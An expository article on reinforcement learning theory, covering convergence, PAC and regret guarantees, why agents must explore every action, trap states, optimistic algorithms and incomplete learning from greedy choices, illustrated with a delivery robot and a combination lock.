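# Learning guarantees in reinforcement learning when exploration is restricted

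## Reinforcement learning and the kinds of guarantee it offers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the results of their own actions. The designer specifies a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The field has many theorems about how well such agents will eventually act and how much reward they will lose while learning. Most of these theorems assume that the agent explores, meaning that it keeps taking actions to learn their effects even when its current estimates favour other actions.

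Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from the ground floor of an office building to the second floor, and has always taken the lift rather than the stairs. After ten thousand rides, it has an excellent estimate of how well the lift works but no data on the stairs. The stairs might halve the delivery time, or the robot might tip over on them and break, and its records can't distinguish these cases. An image classifier gets its training data from someone else, but the robot's data come from its own past choices, so an early habit can keep it from collecting the observations that would correct that habit.

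### Tasks, policies and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

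The discount factor shrinks rewards that lie further off. The value of a state *s* under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under π. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action *a* first and follows π from then on.

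An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Its values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a fundamental result:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that *s′* comes next, and *a′* ranges over the actions available in *s′*. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The optimal values are the equation's only solution, and an agent with a table of $Q^*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the largest entry in each state.

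Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If the lift route takes six actions and the stairs take three, the lift is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the stairs are worth 0.9², or 0.81. A robot whose table started at zero and that has only taken the lift has 0.59 in the entry for the lift and 0 in the entry for the stairs. If it always picks the action with the larger entry, it will never try the stairs.

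### Whose behaviour the agent learns about

The robot cannot solve the Bellman equations directly, because it does not know *P* and *R*. It has only a list of transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and it uses each one to correct its table. The algorithm SARSA makes this correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate η sets the step size, and *a′* is the action the agent will actually take next. Q-learning replaces $Q(s',a')$ with the largest entry, $\max_{b} Q(s',b)$. SARSA is therefore an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy that collects the data, while Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different policy, in this case the optimal one.

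The difference between SARSA and Q-learning matters when exploration is dangerous. If the robot takes a random step one time in twenty and its corridor runs beside an open stairwell, SARSA's estimate for the corridor includes the occasional fall, because random steps are part of the policy it evaluates. Q-learning's target assumes the best action from the next state onward, so its estimate leaves out falls caused by later random steps. Each estimate is correct for the policy it describes, but a robot that keeps exploring while relying on Q-learning's estimates will fall more often than they imply.

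Off-policy methods can also use data from other sources. Murphy mentions older versions of the policy and the logs of existing systems. The agent can therefore learn about actions it doesn't take itself, but only if the data include them. If no earlier robot climbed the stairs either, the entry for the stairs stays at its starting value.

### Four standards of success

The early theorems concern convergence to the optimal policy. Murphy gives the standard result that the estimates in tabular Q-learning converge to $Q^*$ if the learning rate shrinks properly and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Strehl and colleagues point out that such results guarantee nothing about performance after a finite amount of experience. Learning $Q^*$ also does not ensure good behavior, since a robot that takes random steps forever can learn $Q^*$ perfectly and still keep stumbling. The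 result also applies only to tables, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting among the field's practical weaknesses.

A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") replaces the missing deadline with a limit on the number of mistakes. In the definition that Strehl and colleagues take from Sham Kakade's work of 2003, a mistake is any time step at which the agent's current policy falls more than ε short of the best value available from the state it is in:

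$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

$\mathcal{A}_t$ is the policy that the algorithm is following at time *t*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such steps must stay below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). A polynomial bound can still be large. For R-MAX, an algorithm that builds an approximate model of the MDP, the bound is $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ for *S* states and *A* actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 40 trillion steps. This is a worst-case figure, and Strehl and colleagues warn that such bounds can be far too pessimistic for MDPs in practice. More important here, the definition doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are.

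Regret takes account of how bad they are. It is the reward that a reference policy would have earned over a period minus the reward that the agent earned. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, work without discounting and use the best achievable average reward per step, $\rho^*$, as the reference:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

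This sum includes every loss during learning. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Auer and colleagues prove that their algorithm UCRL2 has, with high probability, regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, again up to logarithmic factors, so running it four times as long halves the bound on the average loss. *D* is the diameter of the MDP, the average travel time by the quickest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. It is finite, and the bound informative, only if the agent can get from every state to every other.

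An algorithm with sublinear regret can still make disastrous choices, provided they become rare enough. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where an algorithm with optimal regret could assign the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. A PAC algorithm, by contrast, may fall short of the optimal return by ε/2 in every episode. Many do, because they stop learning once they have found a policy that is good enough.

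Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a PAC bound with small ε, even in a task with a single state and two slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½. A learner with a PAC bound tries the worse machine only finitely often. If the second machine instead pays out with probability ½ + 2ε, there is some chance that the learner sees the same poor results in its few trials, abandons what is now the better machine, and loses ε on every later play. To keep expected regret sublinear in both cases, the learner must keep trying both machines forever.

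The conflict is weaker if the regret bound need only hold with high probability. Dann and colleagues propose Uniform-PAC, a limit on mistakes that applies to every ε at once and implies both convergence and a good high-probability regret bound. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), with clinical trials in mind, object in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm meeting this standard can still use a terrible policy late in learning. Their stricter standard caps the shortfall in each round by a function that shrinks over time, at best roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. This cap is too loose to rule out any policy in the opening rounds, so it protects later patients in a trial but not the first ones.

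Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from the situation it has reached, whatever it lost on the way. The idea comes from work on very general environments, where states need not recur. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish a strong form, in which the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, from a weak form, in which only the average gap over time does. Both forms compare values from the agent's own history onward. An agent that meets the weak form may keep making serious errors forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero.

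Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least for computable discount functions. The policies they considered choose each action by a fixed rule, so for any such policy they could construct an environment with a reward where the agent never looks. This is harder to do when the agent explores at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed a randomly exploring agent that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

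### A robot that ruins itself on the first day

Under a new reward scheme, the delivery robot earns 1 per step for good work. On its first morning it tries the staircase, earns nothing for that step, and falls into a shaft it can never leave. The most it can earn there is 0.1 per step, by transmitting its position, which it does at every step from then on.

This robot meets the standard of asymptotic optimality. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes such an agent as one that "will eventually perform optimally from its position", and the robot's position is the shaft. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because from there its policy and the optimal policy coincide.

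The PAC standard leads to the same conclusion, which is more surprising because it is supposed to count mistakes. With γ = 0.9, the robot could have obtained a value of 10 before the fall, but committing to the stairs reduced this to 0.9, which counts as one mistake. In the shaft, the best available value is 1 and the robot attains it, so the count stays at one.

The robot's regret grows by 0.9 per step against the reference policy, reaching 900,000 after a million steps, and the average loss per step never shrinks. This result depends on how regret is defined. Auer and colleagues compare the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path through the building. They note that Strehl and Littman had earlier measured the loss along the learner's path, and by that measure the robot would lose nothing more after the fall.

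The convergence theorem does not apply, because the robot will never return to the corridors. Its table entries for the rest of the building stay as they were on the first morning, so its policy as a whole never becomes optimal unless those entries were already right.

Anyone who pays for robots will prefer a guarantee of low regret. However, no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment, because some environments contain traps. A trap is a set of states with poor reward that the agent cannot leave, and an agent new to the environment cannot know which actions lead into one. More forgiving standards exist partly because agents can meet them.

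### Whether the agent can, will and should explore

The word "exploration" covers three matters that are easily confused. The first is whether an agent *can* visit every state, which depends on the environment and the agent's current state. The robot could reach every corridor until it fell. Some states are unreachable from the start. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the example of mountain car, a standard test problem whose list of states pairs every position with every speed, including combinations that no policy can produce.

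Whether the agent *will* visit everything depends on its learning rule. The lift-riding robot passes the foot of the stairs every day but never climbs them. Its records look normal, since the parcels arrive and the lift performs as predicted. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on suboptimal policies without any sign of a problem, and this robot would be an example.

A proof that exploration leads to optimal behaviour does not settle whether the robot should explore, which also depends on what harm a trial might do and to whom. In a simulator, the robot can fall ten thousand times with no loss beyond the electricity used. In the building, somebody has to decide whether saving three steps on each delivery is worth the risk of losing the robot or having it land on a person, and that decision requires knowledge of the staircase that the robot does not have.

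## The requirement to try every action in every state

A robot that always takes the lift never corrects its table entry for the stairs. The convergence theorem for Q-learning excludes this case because it assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Any algorithm needs an assumption of this kind unless it is given some information about the environment in advance.

### The convergence theorem for Q-learning

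With its terms regrouped, the Q-learning update is a weighted average of the old table entry and a new estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q(s,a) + \eta_n\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here *n* counts how often the agent has tried action *a* in state *s*, so each state-action pair has its own sequence of learning rates. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that in a finite MDP with bounded rewards the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent tries every pair infinitely often and the learning rates of every pair satisfy

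$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \eta_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \eta_n^2 < \infty$$

The conditions on the two sums control how fast the learning rate shrinks. The arbitrary starting value has weight $(1-\eta_1)(1-\eta_2)(1-\eta_3)\cdots$ in the entry, and this product goes to zero only if the rates have an infinite sum. With rates of $1/(n+1)^2$, for example, half of the starting value would remain forever. The sum of squares has to be finite so that random variation in rewards and transitions averages out. A constant rate of 0.1 fails this second requirement, and the latest outcome always makes up a tenth of the entry. Rates of $1/(n+1)$ meet both requirements.

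The proof by Watkins and Dayan shows how the guarantee depends on these visits. They imagine writing each transition on a card and stacking the cards in order. To simulate an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate used for that transition. If the coin lands heads, the player replays the card and continues from the next state with the cards below it. Otherwise, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom of the deck receives the starting value from the table. Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-learning table always holds the optimal values for this card game, and that the game comes to match the real MDP as the deck grows. If the deck has no card for the stairs, every search for one ends at the bottom and returns the starting value, even if the deck holds thousands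 of cards for the lift.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (1993), and Tsitsiklis, in work published in 1994, reached the same result using stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that approach a solution by noisy corrections. An exact update using the true probabilities would shrink the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ. The real update uses a single sampled outcome, which is correct on average, and the noise cancels over many visits. Because the argument concerns the largest error in the whole table, it fails if even one entry is neglected. That entry keeps its error, which can spread to the entries for actions that lead to its state.

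Jaakkola and colleagues include the requirement to visit every state-action pair in their condition on learning rates. They set a pair's learning rate to zero at every step on which the agent does not update that pair, so the rates can have an infinite sum only if the agent updates the pair infinitely often.

### Two buildings that produce the same data

Suppose two buildings are identical except for their stairs. In one, the stairs are a good short cut. In the other, a step is missing and the robot breaks. If *h* is a record of everything the robot has done and seen, its probability is

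$$\Pr(h) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the part of the record available when the robot chooses its action at step *t*. The buildings differ only in the factor for taking the stairs. If the record contains no attempt at the stairs, that factor never appears, and both buildings produce the record with exactly the same probability.

A learner with the same record in both buildings has to draw the same conclusion or, if it randomizes, draw each conclusion with the same probability. Whether it concludes that the stairs are good or bad, it is wrong in one of the buildings. This argument applies to any learning algorithm, so more computation or better statistics would not help.

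A few trials are enough to tell the buildings apart if the outcome is always the same. When outcomes are random, a run of bad luck could make the learner abandon the better option, as with the two slot machines. On a staircase that the robot climbs successfully nine times in ten, five failures in a row still happen with probability 1 in 100,000. Waiting for more failures makes the error rarer but doesn't eliminate it, so a finite number of trials can't provide the theorem's guarantee of convergence with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinite trials may seem a strong condition, but they add that in random environments no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

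Their remark holds for a learner that knows nothing in advance about the untried state-action pairs. If the robot's designers know that no route takes fewer than six steps, and the lift takes six, the robot can ignore the stairs and still be optimal. Its entry for the stairs may be wrong, but the stairs' true value cannot exceed the lift's.

### Exploring forever at a falling rate

Purely random behaviour can satisfy the theorem, but the agent's own performance then never improves. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied how an agent can meet the condition and also come to act well. They define a class of exploration rules that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A rule belongs to this class if the agent

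- takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and
- in the limit, chooses the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1.

The standard example is a form of epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. In the GLIE version, as Murphy describes it, this probability gradually falls to zero. It must fall slowly enough, and Singh and colleagues prove that a probability of $c/n(s)$ works, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and *c* lies between 0 and 1. The sum of $c/n$ over all visits is infinite, which ensures infinitely many random choices. With $c/n^2$ the sum would be finite, and the agent would eventually stop making random choices.

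Infinite exploration can still be very sparse. With *c* = 0.5, a robot that passes the foot of the stairs a million times will make about seven random choices there, and about eleven in a billion passes. With two actions available, only about half of these choices will be to take the stairs. The condition holds, but the robot could take a very long time to discover a good staircase.

For Q-learning, a GLIE rule is a way to make the agent's behaviour converge along with its table. SARSA is on-policy, so it needs the rule even for its table to converge to $Q^*$. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9 in which continued exploration can change which action SARSA ranks higher. Without exploration, the better action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, the first action is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because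 the first leads to a state where a random step loses a lot of reward.

With fixed exploration of this kind, SARSA still converges, but to the best policy among those that explore at the given rate. That policy may be more useful for a robot that really will keep taking random steps near a stairwell. Singh and colleagues point out that this is odd, though, because convergence requires the learning rate to fall to zero, so the agent keeps exploring forever after it can no longer learn from what it finds. An agent whose exploration fades has a different weakness, since it adapts more and more slowly if the building changes.

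A greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best, does not satisfy the condition and in general does not converge to an optimal policy. Singh and colleagues nevertheless list several successes of greedy agents, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling lifts. Backgammon may be a favourable case because the dice lead even a greedy player to many different positions. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for success in every finite MDP, but an agent that violates them can still do well in a particular one.

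All these results assume a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. When the table would be too large to store, designers replace it with a formula that estimates values from features of the state. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* proves that SARSA with a linear formula converges if every action keeps at least a fixed minimum probability. Approximating $Q^*$ would require exploration to fade to zero, which violates that condition, so the convergence result would no longer apply. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, have a related requirement about which states the agent visits.

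### When random choice cannot reach every state

A GLIE rule makes the agent try every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often, but it cannot by itself ensure that the agent keeps visiting every state. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that every state can be reached from every other. They prove that in such an MDP, this much exploration takes the agent to every state infinitely often. The robot's building is not communicating, because the robot cannot get out of the shaft.

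Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, give a version of this condition for tasks in which the agent tries to reach a target and only the probability of success matters. Each episode begins in the same state and ends in a terminal state, which may be the target or a failure. An "end component" is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and travel between any two states. If no end component contains a non-terminal state, and every state is reachable from the start, then an agent using epsilon-greedy exploration at a fixed rate tries every action in every non-terminal state infinitely often.

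Chang and Bansal's condition is stricter than exploration alone requires. A circular corridor with an exit is an end component because a robot could go round it forever, but a robot that sometimes acts at random will eventually take the exit. Random actions fail to get the robot out only when it is in a region that no action leads out of. Chang and Bansal need the stricter condition for their proof because, without a discount factor, errors in the table shrink only if the expected time to the end of an episode is finite under every policy, which rules out a corridor that a policy could circle forever.

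If engineers lift the robot out of the shaft and return it to the entrance, the fall only ends an episode and learning continues. Without this reset, the robot can never explore the rest of the building, so we can conclude little about its learning from a proof that assumes resets.

### Starting episodes anywhere

Designers who control a simulator can begin each episode in a randomly chosen state with a randomly chosen action, a method called exploring starts. Every state-action pair then has some chance of being the starting point, so the agent does not have to reach remote states on its own. In Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, the agent follows its current greedy policy after the first action and estimates each pair's value by averaging the total rewards observed from that pair onward.

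For more than two decades, it was an open question whether this simple algorithm always converges to an optimal policy. Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, recount that Tsitsiklis proved convergence in 2002 for discounted tasks in which every state-action pair starts episodes equally often. Wang and Ross proved convergence without requiring either condition, but only for tasks in which an optimal policy never returns to the same state within an episode. These include all episodic tasks without randomness and some random ones, such as blackjack.

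Exploring starts do not guarantee in general that the agent learns the optimal values. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) presents a task with three states arranged in a ring. In each state, the action "move" earns a reward of 1 and "stay" earns nothing, so the agent should always move. Every state-action pair has a positive chance of starting each episode, but the remaining starts depend on the agent's current estimates. From one set of starting estimates, 99.6% of simulated runs converged to a point where both actions had an estimated value of about 1.6 in every state. The true optimal value is about 5.3.

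The failure comes from the sizes of the updates. Oliviers and Vinnicombe use the average of all observed returns, so the *n*th observation of a pair has weight 1/*n*. During most of the run, the agent updates "move" more often than "stay", so each new observation of "move" counts for less. When the agent occasionally adopts the optimal policy, both estimates rise, but the estimate for "stay" rises faster because its updates are larger. It overtakes the estimate for "move", and the agent abandons the optimal policy. Q-learning avoids this problem because its target always uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whereas a Monte Carlo average keeps returns from earlier, poor policies.

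In that example, the algorithm updates only the state-action pair that starts each episode. Oliviers and Vinnicombe also prove that this version can be repaired by dividing the learning rate by the probability of the starting action given the starting state, which balances the updates within each state. The designer does not need to know how often each state occurs. In chess, this means tracking probabilities over tens of legal moves instead of about 10⁴⁵ positions.

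The better-known version updates every pair at its first appearance in an episode. Oliviers and Vinnicombe use a ring of 13 states to give strong evidence, but not a full proof, that this version can get stuck at a suboptimal point. Without noise, the estimates settle there. The researchers also simulated 40,000 noisy runs of a billion steps each, starting from different amounts of earlier data. According to the formula they fitted to the results, about one run in five escaped when the average for "stay" started with 3,000 observations, and about one in 10,000 escaped when it started with 12,000. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped.

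These schedules of starting points are carefully designed, and a designer who starts all pairs equally often is unlikely to produce one. They still show that visiting every pair infinitely often is not sufficient for every reasonable learning rule. The theorem for Q-learning requires conditions on the learning rates as well as on the visits.

### How long "eventually" can be

A guarantee of eventual convergence may have little practical value, as a combination lock illustrates. Suppose a lock has 20 states in a row and two buttons. In each state, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. In the last state, the correct button opens the lock, gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. The agent can reach every state from every other, so pressing buttons at random meets the visiting condition, and Q-learning will converge.

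Each attempt succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. Since most attempts fail within a step or two, the first success takes about 2.1 million button presses on average. Ten more states would multiply the number of presses by about a thousand.

Epsilon-greedy exploration can do far worse. All estimates are zero before the first success, so the agent's greedy choice depends only on how it breaks ties. Suppose it always breaks ties in favor of the left button, the left button is wrong in ten of the 20 states, and it chooses at random one time in ten. It presses the correct button with probability 0.95 in ten states and 0.05 in the other ten, so it succeeds about once in 17 trillion attempts.

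Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, make the cost of rare visits explicit. They study Q-learning with a constant learning rate η and assume that the agent draws each state-action pair independently from a fixed distribution. The decay rate in their error bound is

$$\rho = 1 - \eta\, d_{\min}(1-\gamma)$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest pair. A factor of ρ per step means slow progress if ρ is close to 1. Take η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent sampled all 40 pairs of the lock equally often, this factor would halve an error in about 2,800 steps. Under random play, the agent makes the final correct press only once in about two million steps, and halving takes about 145 million.

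Even after an agent has reached the goal and collected the data it needs, learning can be slow because of how the algorithm uses those data. Chang and Bansal tested their algorithm on firewire, a benchmark task with the target 76 steps from the start. The agent chose its actions at random and reached the target in every episode. After 280 million samples, the plain version of the algorithm still had an error of 1.0 in the value of the starting state, the largest error possible for a probability. Information about the target moves back through the table only one state per episode, and each entry averages it with all the earlier, uninformative estimates. When they applied each episode's updates in reverse order, the error fell to zero within 215 samples.

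### Optimism about untried actions

The lock is hard for random exploration because nothing leads the agent back to the furthest point it has reached. Optimistic algorithms lead it back by assigning high value to actions it has not tried.

R-MAX does this in the simplest way. The designer tells it the highest possible reward, and until the agent has tried a state-action pair some fixed number of times, R-MAX assumes that the pair leads to this reward forever. After that, it uses the average of the observed outcomes. The agent always follows the policy that is optimal under the resulting model. When it tries an untried action, it either gains reward or learns not to be misled by that action again.

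On the lock, one trial of each button in each state is enough because the outcomes are not random. The agent tries a button in the first state. If that button is wrong, it tries the other and reaches the second state, where both buttons are new. After an error in the tenth state, the agent returns to the start, then uses the buttons it already knows to get back and try the remaining one. Even if its first guess is wrong in every state, it opens the lock within 230 steps, compared with about 2.1 million for random play.

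Optimism also relaxes the requirement to try everything. The agent ignores an untried state-action pair if even the most favourable assumption about it would not improve on what the agent already has. This relies on prior knowledge of the highest possible reward, just as the robot relies on its designers' knowledge that no route can beat the lift.

UCRL2, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, uses statistical confidence instead of a fixed number of trials. It considers every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the observed averages to remain plausible, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the optimal policy for it. It recomputes this policy when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Its regret bound, of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, grows with the diameter *D*, the longest expected travel time between any two states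 by the quickest route. The diameter of the lock is 19, because an agent that knows the buttons can get from the first state to the last in 19 steps, although a random agent needs millions.

The diameter limits how much reward the agent can lose from a mistake. An agent that ends up in a bad state can return to the best one in at most *D* steps on average, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 on each step. Auer and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in the worst case, so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

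The bound is loose for small problems. An agent that opens the lock every 20 steps earns 0.05 per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on UCRL2's average loss falls below 0.05 only after about 115 million steps, long after random play would first open the lock. But the time random play needs grows much faster with the number of states. With 60 states, the bound becomes informative after about 90 billion steps, while random play needs about 2 × 10¹⁸, a difference far too large for the ignored factors to offset.

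Optimism has a drawback in the robot's building that doesn't appear in the lock, where every error means only a short walk back to the start. An R-MAX robot would assume that the untried staircase gives the highest possible reward and would head for it early on. The same optimism makes the algorithm efficient. If the staircase leads to a shaft with no way out, the diameter is infinite and the regret bound guarantees nothing.

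## Learners that stop exploring, by accident or by calculation

An R-MAX robot climbs the untried staircase because it assumes the staircase leads to the best possible outcome. A learner without this optimism may give up on an action after a few bad results, even if that action is better than the one it takes instead, and then never collect the data that would correct the error. Economists call this incomplete learning. It can happen by accident, when a learner treats its estimates as correct and some are wrong through bad luck, or by calculation, when a learner decides that further information isn't worth the reward it would give up to get it.

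### How bad luck becomes permanent

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or "arms". It knows that arm A pays 0.5 per play. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 0.1 on average, but the learner doesn't know this. The learner starts with B and, being greedy, keeps playing it as long as B's average payout so far is at least 0.5. If the average drops below 0.5, the learner switches to A permanently, because only further plays of B could raise B's average.

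B's average is below 0.5 exactly when its losses outnumber its wins. The balance of wins minus losses starts at 0, rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, and the learner leaves B when the balance reaches −1. This is the gambler's-ruin problem, which asks how likely a gambler with a small stake is to go broke against a bank with unlimited money. Let *q* be the probability that the balance ever falls one point below its present level. Either the next play loses, or it wins and the balance must then fall by one point twice:

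$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6, and the smaller one applies because the balance tends to rise. The learner therefore abandons the better arm forever with probability two thirds, after an average of five plays of B. Averaged over all such learners, regret eventually grows by about 0.067 per step without limit.

If B instead pays out with probability 0.4, it is worse than A, and the balance tends to fall. It reaches −1 with certainty, again after five plays on average. A learner that overestimates B will therefore always find out, because the mistake leads it to play B, but one that underestimates B plays A instead and learns nothing about B.

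The designer can make the accident less likely by crediting B with ten imaginary wins at the start. The balance must then fall by 11 points, and the learner abandons the better version of B with probability (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%. But if B is the worse arm, the learner needs an average of 55 plays, instead of five, to give it up.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that the name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March studied people and organisations, and argued that their apparent dislike of risk and change may come from how they learn. A learner that repeats what has worked is biased against risky and unfamiliar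 options, even if it has no preference about risk as such. In the slot machine example, the learner would never have abandoned a version of B that paid exactly 0.6 on every play.

Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor. The imaginary wins have the same two effects. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports a similar pattern in a standard reinforcement learning model, where the agent is more likely to choose options with higher estimated values. The agent avoids a risky but better option mainly when its estimates give recent outcomes a large weight, its choices strongly favour the highest estimate, or both.

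The bias can appear even if the learner never abandons an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two payoffs. If their average is positive, it observes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all its observations then has an expected value of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. In expectation, ten further observations bring a first average of +1 down to 1/6, while one further observation brings a first average of −1 up only to −2/3.

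This bias disappears as learners collect more samples, so it is milder than the greedy learner's permanent error. A Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and updates these probabilities as data arrive, would take the sample size into account. Denrell proves that Bayesian estimates are correct on average over all the cases that the prior describes. However, if the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples, more than half of the learners still end up with estimates below the prior's mean. The average is correct because the other learners' estimates are further above that mean.

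### Acting as if the estimate were correct

Engineers and economists often use a rule called certainty equivalence, in which they estimate the unknown quantities and then choose the action that would be best if the estimates were correct. The greedy learner applies this rule to the average payout of B. In more complex problems, a learner using the rule can get stuck even without a run of bad luck, because the action it chooses may reveal nothing about the unknown quantities.

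Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a close relative of this rule. A seller offers a product to one customer at a time and knows that one of two demand models is true. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability

$$1.4 - 0.9p \quad \text{or} \quad 0.8 - 0.3p$$

The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and about 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a sale probability of 0.5, so the seller learns nothing about which formula is true, whether or not the customer buys.

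Suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds. The average of the two formulas, weighted by these beliefs, is $1 - 0.5p$, which earns the most revenue at a price of 1. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, keeps the same beliefs and charges 1 again. In the long run, it loses about 8% of the achievable revenue if the first formula is true and about 6% if the second is. The price can also approach 1 when the seller starts with different beliefs. As it does, each sale becomes less informative, and Harrison and colleagues show that learning can stop before the seller knows which formula is true.

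Here the seller can avoid this simply by never charging a price close to 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast under any policy that keeps the two predicted sale probabilities at least a fixed distance apart. They also give two modified versions of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the true model, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

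The same difficulty arises in adaptive control, where a controller must regulate a system while learning how it responds. Suppose a heater's output is $a + bu$, where *u* is the control setting and *a* and *b* are unknown. A controller that always uses the setting 2 can learn $a + 2b$ but not *a* or *b* separately, so it cannot predict the output at other settings. Control engineers therefore require persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough to identify the unknown parameters. Controllers are usually meant to hold a system steady, which tends to violate this requirement. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, trace proofs of such failures in control to Lai and Robbins (1982) and Keskin and Zeevi (2018).

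### When stopping is the best plan

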